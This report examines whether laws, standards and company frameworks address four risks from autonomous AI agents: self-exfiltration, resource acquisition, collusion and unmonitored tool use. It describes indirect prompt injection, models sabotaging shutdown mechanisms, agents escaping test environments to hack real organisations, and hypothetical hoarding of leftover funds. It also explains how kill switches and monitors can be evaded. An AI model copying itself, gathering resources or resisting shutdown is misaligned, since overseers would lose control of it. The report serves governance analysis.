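# Risks from autonomous AI agents that current guidance does not address

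## What autonomous agents are and the four risks examined

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions in pursuit of a goal, often over many steps. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent with a job to do will search the web, write and run code, send email, fill in forms or spend money until it finishes, or until something stops it. Researchers have no agreed definition. The one in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is easy to apply: an agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents. (Anthropic makes the Claude models.)

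Most AI agents do routine work. The four risks are things an agent might do without being asked or without being noticed: copy itself to another computer, acquire money and computing power, coordinate with other agents against the people they work for, and act through tools that no one is monitoring. Laws, official guidance and company rules on AI have multiplied, and this report examines which of these risks they still don't address.

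### How an agent carries out a task

Suppose a hotel's washing machines break down. The manager asks the hotel's AI purchasing agent to find and book a laundry that can collect the linen starting Monday, spending no more than €2,000.

The agent is built around a model, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn one stretch of text into another. The model cannot open a web page or pay a bill by itself, so the software around it, called scaffolding, does these things. The scaffolding puts together a document for the model to read, containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, notes from earlier jobs and the manager's request. The model replies with text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, for example a search for commercial laundries near a given postcode. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the results to the document and passes it all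 back to the model. This cycle may repeat dozens of times.

The search finds four laundries. The agent can write to each in turn, or it can start sub-agents, each a new run of a model with its own small task, and have each one get a quote from one laundry. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a range from a single agent on a single thread of work to an orchestrator that works through a queue continuously, with people stepping in only when something fails.

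One laundry is free on Monday and quotes €1,740. To book it, the agent needs credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and card numbers that identify the hotel to other computer systems. The laundry's website cannot distinguish a password typed by a person from one typed by a program. The agent fills in the form and calls the payment tool, and the bank moves the money. The scaffolding might first pause and show the manager an "approve" button, or refuse any payment above a limit, but only if somebody set it up to do so. Finally, the agent writes a line to its memory, a store of text that remains after the job ends. That line will be in the document the model reads the next time the hotel needs a laundry.

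Real purchasing systems are close to the hotel's agent, which buys without an employee's approval. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US manufacturer Toro, whose AI systems study tariffs and commodity prices and recommend purchases that an employee only has to accept.

An agent's performance depends on its scaffolding as well as its model, so testing the model does not fully test the agent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the same tasks on two testing systems and found that two of five models did significantly better on one of the systems, apparently because its scaffolding suited them. The difference was small, but a deployer who adds new tools, credentials and a long memory can make a much larger one.

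### Developer, deployer and operator

Three companies may be involved in the laundry booking. The developer trained the model. The deployer rented access to it, wrote the scaffolding and offered the agent to hotels as a product. The operator is whoever is running the agent at the time, here the hotel. The roles are split for ordinary commercial reasons, since few firms can train a leading model, many can build software on top of one, and a hotel wants only the finished service. One company can also fill all three roles, as Anthropic does when its own engineers use Claude Code, its coding agent.

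Each company sees a different part of what happened. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group its customers' separate requests into a single session of agent activity. It can examine one tool call (one use of one tool) but often cannot tell how the calls fit together, or even whether a financial trade that Claude ordered took place. In the hotel's case, the developer receives fragments of text, the deployer can see the whole run if it keeps logs, and the hotel finds a charge on its card. A rule that requires "the company" to notice an agent behaving oddly must therefore specify which of the three it means, because that determines how much odd behavior will be noticed.

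The operator can also change without the other two agreeing. Anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights can run the model and become its operator.

### How long agents work alone, and how widely

The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

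p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

where *p* is the agent's chance of success and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to that agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* equals one half, which works out as e^(a/b).

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, at 60 minutes, with a confidence interval from 32 to 106 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, reached 320 minutes, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and had become harder to measure. According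 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgment.

The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. A 60-minute horizon does not mean that the agent can work unsupervised for an hour, a reading METR rejects outright. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person an hour may take an agent only a fraction of that time.

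The number itself is not very firm either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. It found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that increases by the same multiple are not equally difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

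A stronger criticism is that benchmark tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared a projected horizon of 26.7 hours with OpenAI's data on tasks from its own staff and found a ratio of 133, which would make the horizon on real work about 12 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure was an extrapolation from other test scores, not a direct METR measurement, so the ratio probably overstates the gap. There is still a gap, however. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

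An agent's inability to do a researcher's job is less reassuring than it seems for the risks examined here. Such an agent can still copy a file, open an account or make a payment. Agents do best at short tasks like these, which have a clear result.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code is the better source on how long agents actually run. It measured turns, which last from when the agent starts work to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The duration exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped monitoring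 it.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. This evidence is limited because Claude did the classifying, the traffic came from one company, and the study is older than most of the models in use by the end of 2026.

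Agents have spread furthest in coding. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled tool calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. In a later study with data up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub (a site where programmers keep and share code) with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. The most common kind of agent therefore works on computers, often with access to code, servers and passwords.

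### The four risks

Self-exfiltration happens when an agent moves its own weights, or a working copy of itself, to a place its operator does not control. An agent that maintains a developer's servers might copy its weights to a rented machine. The hotel's agent has no access to its weights, but it could copy its scaffolding, its memory and a key to the model onto another server and keep running there. If the copies then copy themselves, this is called self-replication.

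Resource acquisition means gathering money, computing power, accounts or access beyond what the task needs. The laundry costs €1,740 and the manager allowed €2,000. If the agent moves the remaining €260 to a prepaid account to make later bookings easier, it has acquired a resource, and it might describe the transfer in its notes as good planning.

Agents collude when they coordinate, without being told to, against the interests of their operators or third parties. For example, two laundries in a town might let agents set their prices. After months of reacting to each other's quotes, the agents could settle on a price well above the competitive one, even though nobody at either laundry asked them to. A hotel that uses either laundry would then pay more.

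Unmonitored tool use covers actions that no person or system records, and recorded actions that nobody reviews in time to matter. The purchasing agent might write a small program and run it on the manager's laptop, where the deployer's log would show that a program ran but not what it did. Or the log might be complete, but the hotel's accountant might not read it until the end of the month, three weeks after the money left. Unlike the other three risks, this one exists even if the agent does nothing wrong, for example if it books the laundry correctly through an unmonitored tool.

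### Misuse and prompt injection

Two better-known dangers can look much the same from outside. One is misuse, in which a person directs the harm. Chhabra and colleagues cite experiments in which OpenAI's Operator agent followed instructions from the security firm Symantec to harvest personal data and automate credential stuffing, which means trying stolen passwords on one site after another. A developer can train its model to refuse such requests, a company can close the user's account, and a court can punish the user.

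In prompt injection, malicious text overrides the instructions the agent is supposed to follow. The direct form, in which the user types the malicious text, is a kind of misuse. The indirect form, in which an outsider plants the text in something the agent will read, is the one that matters as a contrast. For example, one of the four laundries might hide a line on its web page telling any AI system to send the deposit to a different account. The web page and the manager's request both reach the model as text, and the model may follow the wrong one. Chhabra and colleagues describe the EchoLeak case of mid-2025, in which doctored emails could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. They also report that attackers who adapted their methods got past eight defences about half the time.

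A misdirected €1,740 payment looks the same on the hotel's bank statement whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on where the instruction came from. Misuse and injection each have a culprit. When an agent copies itself or hoards money without being told to, there may be no one who intended harm, in which case a rule designed to catch attackers would not help.

These risks sometimes overlap with misuse and prompt injection. Chhabra and colleagues count badly worded requests and the drift of very long conversations as "unintentional" prompt injection. Those cases belong with the agent's own uninstructed behaviour, because no outsider planted anything. An injected instruction can also pass from one agent to the next, which may look like collusion even though a person wrote the instruction. Unmonitored tool use matters for misuse and injection too, because a missing log hides an attacker's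 instruction as well as an agent's own mistake.

### What counts as guidance

"Guidance" here means five kinds of document as they stood on 6 December 2026. Laws and regulations bind the companies they name. Official guidance comes from government bodies and usually has no legal force of its own. Standards come from technical organisations, and companies follow them by choice or because a contract or law refers to them. Company frameworks are rules that AI developers publish for themselves, stating which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find one. Academic profiles are general risk frameworks that university researchers have adapted to one kind of system, such as agents. Bills that no legislature has passed do not count.

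The date matters because the documents have been changing quickly. In 2025, Chhabra and colleagues cited a generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency, as baseline guidance and described its adaptation to autonomous agents as still in progress. Several 2026 documents mention self-replication, resource acquisition or collusion by name.

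## What it takes for guidance to address a risk

A document can list self-replication among twenty other dangers, or it can require a company to test for it and disconnect any agent that tries it. A reader might fairly say that either document addresses the risk, but only the second would change what the company does. This report therefore uses five levels of coverage to distinguish such cases.

### The five levels

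Take the hotel's purchasing agent again, and the €260 it might move to a prepaid account on its own initiative. Guidance on resource acquisition could cover that case at any of these levels:

- *Named*: the document mentions the scenario. A one-line warning about resource acquisition is enough.
- *Assessed*: it asks someone to test for the scenario and describes how. A tester might give the agent a budget larger than the job needs and record what happens to the rest.
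- *Controlled*: it specifies a measure that works even if the agent does not cooperate. The hotel's bank could refuse any payment to an account the manager has not approved.
- *Triggered*: it sets a threshold or event at which a stated action is due. If the agent opens an account, say, the operator cancels its card within the hour.
- *Enforced*: a named party has to comply, and an outsider can check.

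The levels run roughly from weak to strong, but a document can reach a high level without reaching a lower one. For example, a court can enforce a fraud statute that never mentions AI. A rating therefore has to list every level a document reaches, not only the highest.

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers insider threats. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists four requirements under that heading. Three are conventional security measures: background checks on people with access to unreleased weights, training in how to recognise insider threats, and checks of training data for tampering. The other is to build sandboxes, or isolated environments, around models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, which in effect treats the model as a possible insider.

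The sandbox clause names the risk that a model could escape, but it does not assess that risk because it includes no test of whether one could. A rating of the whole Code would also have to consider its separate requirements on security assurance. The clause does count as controlling the risk, because a sandbox does not rely on the model choosing to stay inside, even though the clause lets the developer decide how strong the sandbox is.

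The clause has no trigger, since it attaches no action to an escape attempt. OpenAI's internal procedure has one, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An automated monitor reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff if the agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The procedure specifies an event, a deadline and an action, although 30 minutes is a long time for a coding agent, whose typical turn lasts under a minute.

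Enforcement is harder to rate. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, the chairs who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may still work as a minimum standard of practice. But no developer has to build this particular sandbox, so the clause does not count as enforced on its own, and any legal force it has comes from the Act.

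The rating also depends on the exact scenario. The clause protects a developer's models. If the hotel's agent sets up a working copy of itself on another server, no weights move, and a sandbox at the developer's end doesn't prevent the copying. For that kind of self-exfiltration, the clause rates "named" at best.

### Controls that depend on the agent's compliance

The controlled level depends on the condition "even if the agent does not cooperate", which is harder to apply than it looks. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has published a 55-page risk profile for AI agents. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* calls it the most comprehensive public framework of its kind, but argues that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address".

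The article's main example is shutdown. The Berkeley profile recommends emergency shutdown mechanisms while citing evidence that models sabotaged such mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests. It also calls for safeguards against sabotage but, according to the article, never explains how a mechanism would survive an agent that works around it. The profile also treats shutdown as stopping a single agent, but an agent may have started sub-agents and given them keys, and stopping the parent leaves the others running. The article makes a similar complaint about human checkpoints, which the profile ties to measures such as the number of calls an agent has made or the time it has run unsupervised, because the agent may already have made the important decisions by the time a person looks.

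If a manager stops a purchasing agent after it has sent four sub-agents out for quotes, all four carry on with whatever passwords they hold. An effective measure would have to act on something all the sub-agents need, for instance by cancelling their passwords.

Every tool call an agent makes passes through the scaffolding, which can hold any call for approval. The article therefore goes too far when it objects that checkpoints cannot work because agents do not act in discrete steps. A checkpoint after every fifty calls will miss a payment at the twelfth, but a checkpoint with a threshold of one payment is an approval gate, which is the remedy the article prefers. The article also ends by recommending its author's own catalogue of 48 controls. That catalogue includes a kill switch too, so the same question applies of whether an agent could interfere with it.

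A measure that depends on the agent's compliance does not count as controlling a risk. The test is to suppose that the agent tries to defeat the measure with all the access it has in the scenario, and to ask what would still stop it. A standing instruction to obey stop commands fails this test, though it is worth having because many agents that overstep will be careless rather than resistant. A shutdown that runs on a machine the agent cannot alter passes as long as the agent is on the operator's own computers. The operator cannot shut down a copy running on a rented server, so the same measure can count for one of the four risks and not for another. Advice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners not to give agents broad or unrestricted access passes more easily, because it takes effect before the agent does anything.

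### The claim that no guidance addresses a risk

Written out in full, the claim has three premises:

1. Someone searched a set of documents *D*, as they stood on date *t*.
2. *D* contains every document in force on that date that could bear on scenario *X*.
3. No document in *D* reaches level *L* on *X*.

It follows that on date *t* no guidance addressed *X* at level *L*. Nobody can check this claim without knowing *D*, *t* and *L*. A single document can refute it, but proving it requires premise 2, which remains unconfirmed because no one has read all the guidance. The claim is easier to defend if *L* is set higher, and harder if more documents are searched.

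The claim that current guidance does not address self-exfiltration is false at the named level, because the EU Code names the risk. It is also false at the controlled level for a developer's weights, because of the sandbox clause. That clause does not refute the claim at the triggered level, but OpenAI's 30-minute rule might, if an escape attempt sets off the alarm and a company's internal procedure counts as guidance. Neither document settles the question at the enforced level, where the answer depends on the laws. Two people who read the same documents could therefore give opposite answers and both be right, if they had different levels in mind.

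### Earlier counts of the gaps

Researchers have counted gaps before. Their counts differ partly because they chose different documents, dates and levels.

The largest count comes from MIT. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot, in which researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code more than 950 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since extended the map to over 1,000, using a snapshot from 23 March 2026. The latest published analysis, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), narrows the set to 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

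Each document received one of three scores for each of 24 risk categories: "no coverage", "minimal coverage" (a brief mention with no specific measures) or "good coverage" (measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph). Three of these categories include parts of the risks examined here. The fourth row of the table is for comparison.

| Risk category | Relevant part of its definition | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
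|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | Self-proliferation | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Seeking power, self-proliferation | 38 | 10 |
| Multi-agent risks | Collusion | 9 | 1 |
| Security weaknesses of AI systems | – | 332 | 73 |

Only nine of the 684 documents (1.3%) mention multi-agent risks, and only one covers them well, but it would be false to say that no federal document addresses them. A document with good coverage might call for a risk to be assessed, call for it to be controlled, or treat it as a trigger for action, and the score does not distinguish between these. The score also does not measure enforcement, since the 684 documents include proposals that never became law.

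In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) compare 18 frameworks with their AI auditing firm's own risk categories. Auditors at the firm, Eticas, did the matching by hand. For bias, privacy and security, ten or more frameworks had a close match, but for agentic AI only five did. Three of the five were written specifically for agents: the AIUC-1 standard, a profile from the Cloud Security Alliance and a top-ten list from the software-security group OWASP. The others are IBM's risk atlas and an academic catalogue called AIR 2024. The EU AI Act and NIST's main risk framework had a weaker match, and ISO 42001, the international management standard for AI, had none.

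A match here means that the subjects correspond, which is close to the named level. The 18 frameworks do not include the EU Code of Practice or the leading labs' own safety frameworks, where self-exfiltration was most likely to appear. Eticas also sells audits, so it has some interest in finding that existing documents fall short. But it applies its rule of "named gaps over weak matches" to itself and lists intellectual property as a gap in its own taxonomy.

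In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) counted research papers rather than guidance. Chu selected 116 papers from 1,634 records and placed them on a grid. One axis has seven layers of an agent system, from the underlying model up to governance. The other has four time spans, from attacks that work within a single model call to ones that build up over many sessions or lie dormant in the model's weights. Seven of the 28 cells contained no published defence, and three of those seven contained documented attacks. Slow threats in the top three layers, which include coordination between agents, accounted for only 9 of the 144 placements.

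Chu coded every paper alone and does not claim that the cell counts are more accurate than plus or minus one, so a cell that looks empty might hold a paper. The finding still matters indirectly for guidance, because an agency that wants to require a control has little to work from if nobody has published one.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a blog post (Franklin, 2026), uses the scale closest to the five levels. It scores 21 laws, frameworks, company policies and declarations on 29 risks, with 0 for silence, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. With the risks grouped into eight areas, there was silence in 58% of the 168 pairings of document and area, only a mention in 30%, provisions in 10%, and enforcement in 2% (three or four pairings). No voluntary framework scored a 3 anywhere.

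Franklin also writes that no existing instrument deals coherently with agents acting unsupervised. This is Franklin's judgment after reading the documents. The scores cannot confirm it because the matrix has no row for autonomous agents, which Franklin acknowledges in the same post do not fit cleanly into any of the 29 risks.

### What word searches and machine coding miss

A search for "self-exfiltration" would find the EU's sandbox clause but miss a document that used the MIT taxonomy's word, "self-proliferation". It would also miss a rule that blocked all outgoing traffic from the servers that hold a model's weights, which would control the risk without naming it. The MIT scoring would also miss such a rule by design, because a document gets a score only if it discusses the risk itself.

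Language models also err in the other direction. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its model tends to find coverage that is not there when a document is full of governance language, and its systematic validation study is still under way. Even a small error rate can badly distort the counts for rare risks. Misjudging 1% of the 684 federal documents would mean about seven errors, compared with a total count of nine for multi-agent risks.

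*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reports 83% agreement between a language model's sorting of risks and human coding across seven categories. The model misclassified an entry about the ability of anonymous actors to accumulate resources online, which gave the inventor of Bitcoin as an example. Human coders had filed it under the safety and failures of AI systems, but the model filed it under malicious actors and misuse. A survey that relied on such a model could report plenty of guidance on criminals who use AI and overlook any guidance on agents that gather money by themselves.

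It helps to have a person check a model's classifications. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, GPT-5.2 classified passages, and a person then reviewed the results for each risk against the companies' original documents. But checking cannot fix a category that is too broad. The 123 documents on dangerous capabilities may cover weapons or persuasion without mentioning self-proliferation. None of MIT's 24 categories fits unmonitored tool use. The closest, lack of transparency, is about explaining how a system reaches its decisions rather than recording what it did.

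### Do general duties already cover these risks?

A lawyer might object to this search for gaps because a law can cover AI agents without mentioning them. Fraud is illegal whatever software moved the money, and a company that carelessly lets a program damage someone else's computers may owe compensation whether or not the program is an agent. The gap studies cannot resolve this objection, because the archive behind the MIT map leaves out most general law. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that thin coverage in their data does not show that a risk is inadequately governed.

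The objection is right about enforcement. General law often has courts, penalties and a party who can be held responsible, all of which AI guidance lacks. General law should be credited with enforcement wherever it clearly applies, and any search that excludes it will overstate the gaps.

It is much weaker at the three levels in between. A duty to take reasonable care does not include a test for self-replication or a point at which to cut an agent off. Anyone deciding what care requires would naturally look to the specific guidance, so it matters whether the EU Code becomes a minimum standard. Even general rules written for AI lack this detail. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, finds clear principles in the EU AI Act and the NIST framework but no specific technical measures for assessing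 or managing risks. General duties also tend to apply after the damage, and they need a defendant, which there may not be when an agent is running on a stranger's server.

Regulators do not always extend general rules to new technology. US banks have long had to manage the risks of the mathematical models they use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that the guidance the federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 places generative and agentic AI outside the scope of model risk management. Banks' other legal duties still apply, but their risk managers no longer have the guidance they would have consulted first.

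### Is naming the risk enough for a competent firm?

One could still argue that a warning is enough. A good security team that learns an agent might copy itself already knows how to use firewalls, and detailed instructions go out of date. Khoo and colleagues reject separate controls for each tool for these reasons, and Hung and colleagues warn that overly specific rules may promote the wrong measure. Franklin's scores also give this view some support. Anthropic's voluntary policy averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act, so at least one capable firm had written down more than the law required.

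But competent people can test for the same named risk and get opposite results. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show this with leaks of personal data, a risk that seven of their frameworks cover. In published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4, the model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when asked plainly, 51% after it saw one example of a model giving such data away, and 84% after three examples. A firm that ran only the plain test would have honestly reported that it had no problem. Although the model is old, guidance that only tells firms to "test" for a risk still leaves room for such different results.

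An incident involving AI agents supports the same conclusion. OpenAI is as competent as any firm the objection applies to, yet according to Axios, it overhauled its response system only after agents had escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is one case, and OpenAI already had some response system, but the overhaul came too late to protect Hugging Face.

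A warning also doesn't help anyone outside the firm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* observes that the industry has no shared way to describe or measure an agent's reliability, so a bank's customers, trading partners and examiners all have to rely on the bank's own description of its agents. They can't distinguish a competent firm that did everything right from one that read the warning and did nothing.

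## The documents that apply and whom they bind

Most binding rules written for advanced AI apply only to the few developers that train the largest models. The companies that build and run agents have plenty of advice, some of it more specific about agents than the laws are, but it is voluntary. If the hotel's purchasing agent did something badly wrong, the company that trained the model might have to report it to a regulator within days. The software firm that built the agent and the hotel that runs it would be accountable mainly under ordinary law, such as contract, negligence and data protection.

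### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models, usually their developers, must test them (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay.

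Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

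The duty to "assess and reduce systemic risks" is general, and the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Its safety and security chapter has ten commitments. A developer that signs agrees to write a safety framework, identify and analyse risks, decide whether they are acceptable, add safety and security measures, report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, assign responsibility within the company, report serious incidents and keep records. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Loss of control includes agents that escape or resist oversight.

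Signing the Code is optional. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission cannot fine Meta for ignoring one of the Code's measures, but if a Meta model crosses the threshold, the Commission can fine the company for failing to assess a systemic risk, whatever method Meta has chosen.

The Act has no separate category for agents. It gives deployers some duties but reserves the heavier ones for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Booking a laundry service is not on the list, so an agent that does this with a hotel's passwords and payment card can fall outside the heavier duties, however much freedom it has.

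### California, New York and the reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

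Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It is similar to California's law, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not yet bind anyone on 6 December 2026. From then, New York can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws and the EU Code all set deadlines for reporting incidents to a government body:

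| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
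| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the Code, a signatory also updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

No deadline starts until the developer knows something has happened, and developers often see only fragments of what their customers' agents do. The hotel would probably notice a problem first, but none of these three sets of rules requires it to tell the developer.

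California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers catastrophic harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent could empty the hotel's bank account without meeting any of these conditions.

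### The developers' own frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework share a basic design. Each company lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, sets thresholds for them, tests its models, and plans stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold. Of the five levels of coverage, this design is strongest on triggers. It is weaker on enforcement because each company writes its own rules, judges whether it has met them and can change them.

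The companies have changed their safety policies. In the third version of its policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to hold back a model until specified safeguards were in place, and relied more on public reports about risk. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks under its framework.

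Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework now also breaks California law. It may still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

This arrangement has the side effect of giving a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording in its framework. If a company promises to run a particular test before each release, the attorney general can penalise it for skipping it, whereas a company that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" is much less likely to be penalised. The law does require each framework to cover certain topics, so a company cannot leave it blank.

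### The US key practices on control incidents

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations. On 16 October the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA responded with advice on preventing and handling such incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls this advice the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments in which companies test models.

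The full title of NIST, NSA and CISA's 2026 document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI, and the agencies are not using it to claim that the systems are more intelligent than people. NIST's AI centre has changed its name to match, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

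The document contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

- *Prepare*: build technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- *Detect*: monitor for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitors themselves.
- *Respond*: collect and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- *Recover*: verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume work.
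- *Report*: coordinate with the parties affected, notify the government, and share information publicly.

The technical controls begin with ordinary security. A company should give an agent only the access its task requires, limit its network connections to an approved list where possible, and route them through a monitored gateway. It should also write a policy that sets a response to each of several defined scenarios, and build a way to carry out those responses automatically. Other controls cover copies of model weights and communication between agents.

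The agencies tell companies to design their security expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. This directly addresses the weakness that Stanford Law School's article found in the Berkeley profile, that its controls assume a cooperative agent. A network block on a machine the agent cannot alter meets that standard. The agencies also advise giving agents clear instructions about the limits of a task. Those instructions would not stop an agent that ignored them, but they are only one of ten measures in the same group.

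The advice on monitoring is harder to follow. According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models under test. Yet METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI for this, because the tests produce too much data for people to read. A company that followed the advice would need many more human reviewers or more reliance on controls that work without monitoring, such as blocking all network access. Blocking access costs less than adding reviewers, but it rules out tests that need the live internet.

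The agencies also ask companies to work with independent outside auditors, and want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Critics cited by Johnson complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small research organisations, including METR, instead of established cybersecurity firms. An established firm would know more about investigating a break-in but might know less about why a model broke in, so a company could reasonably want both kinds of organisation.

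### What counts as a control incident

The most useful part of the document may be its definition of an "SI control incident", since companies cannot compare or report incidents until they agree on what one is. An event qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. One or more agents take a significant action.
2. Neither the operator nor an adversary instructed the agent to take it.
3. The action compromises a policy, control or security measure with which the operator defines the scope of the task or ensures human oversight.

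The operator's policy can be implicit. The event can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is a situation that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an event but did not become one.

If the hotel's agent moved the €260 to a prepaid account, the event would meet the definition's second condition, because nobody told the agent to move the money. It would probably meet the third too. The agent would have stayed within the spending limit, but the manager had implicitly limited the spending to laundry, and the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. If the bank blocked the transfer, the event would probably be a near-miss.

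It is less clear whether €260 is "significant". The agencies say that severity can depend on what the agent did and how far it affected other systems, but they have not yet published a scale and list "Incident Severity Scores" under "Areas for Future Work". For now, they ask each organisation to set its own criteria, so one company could record an incident that another would not.

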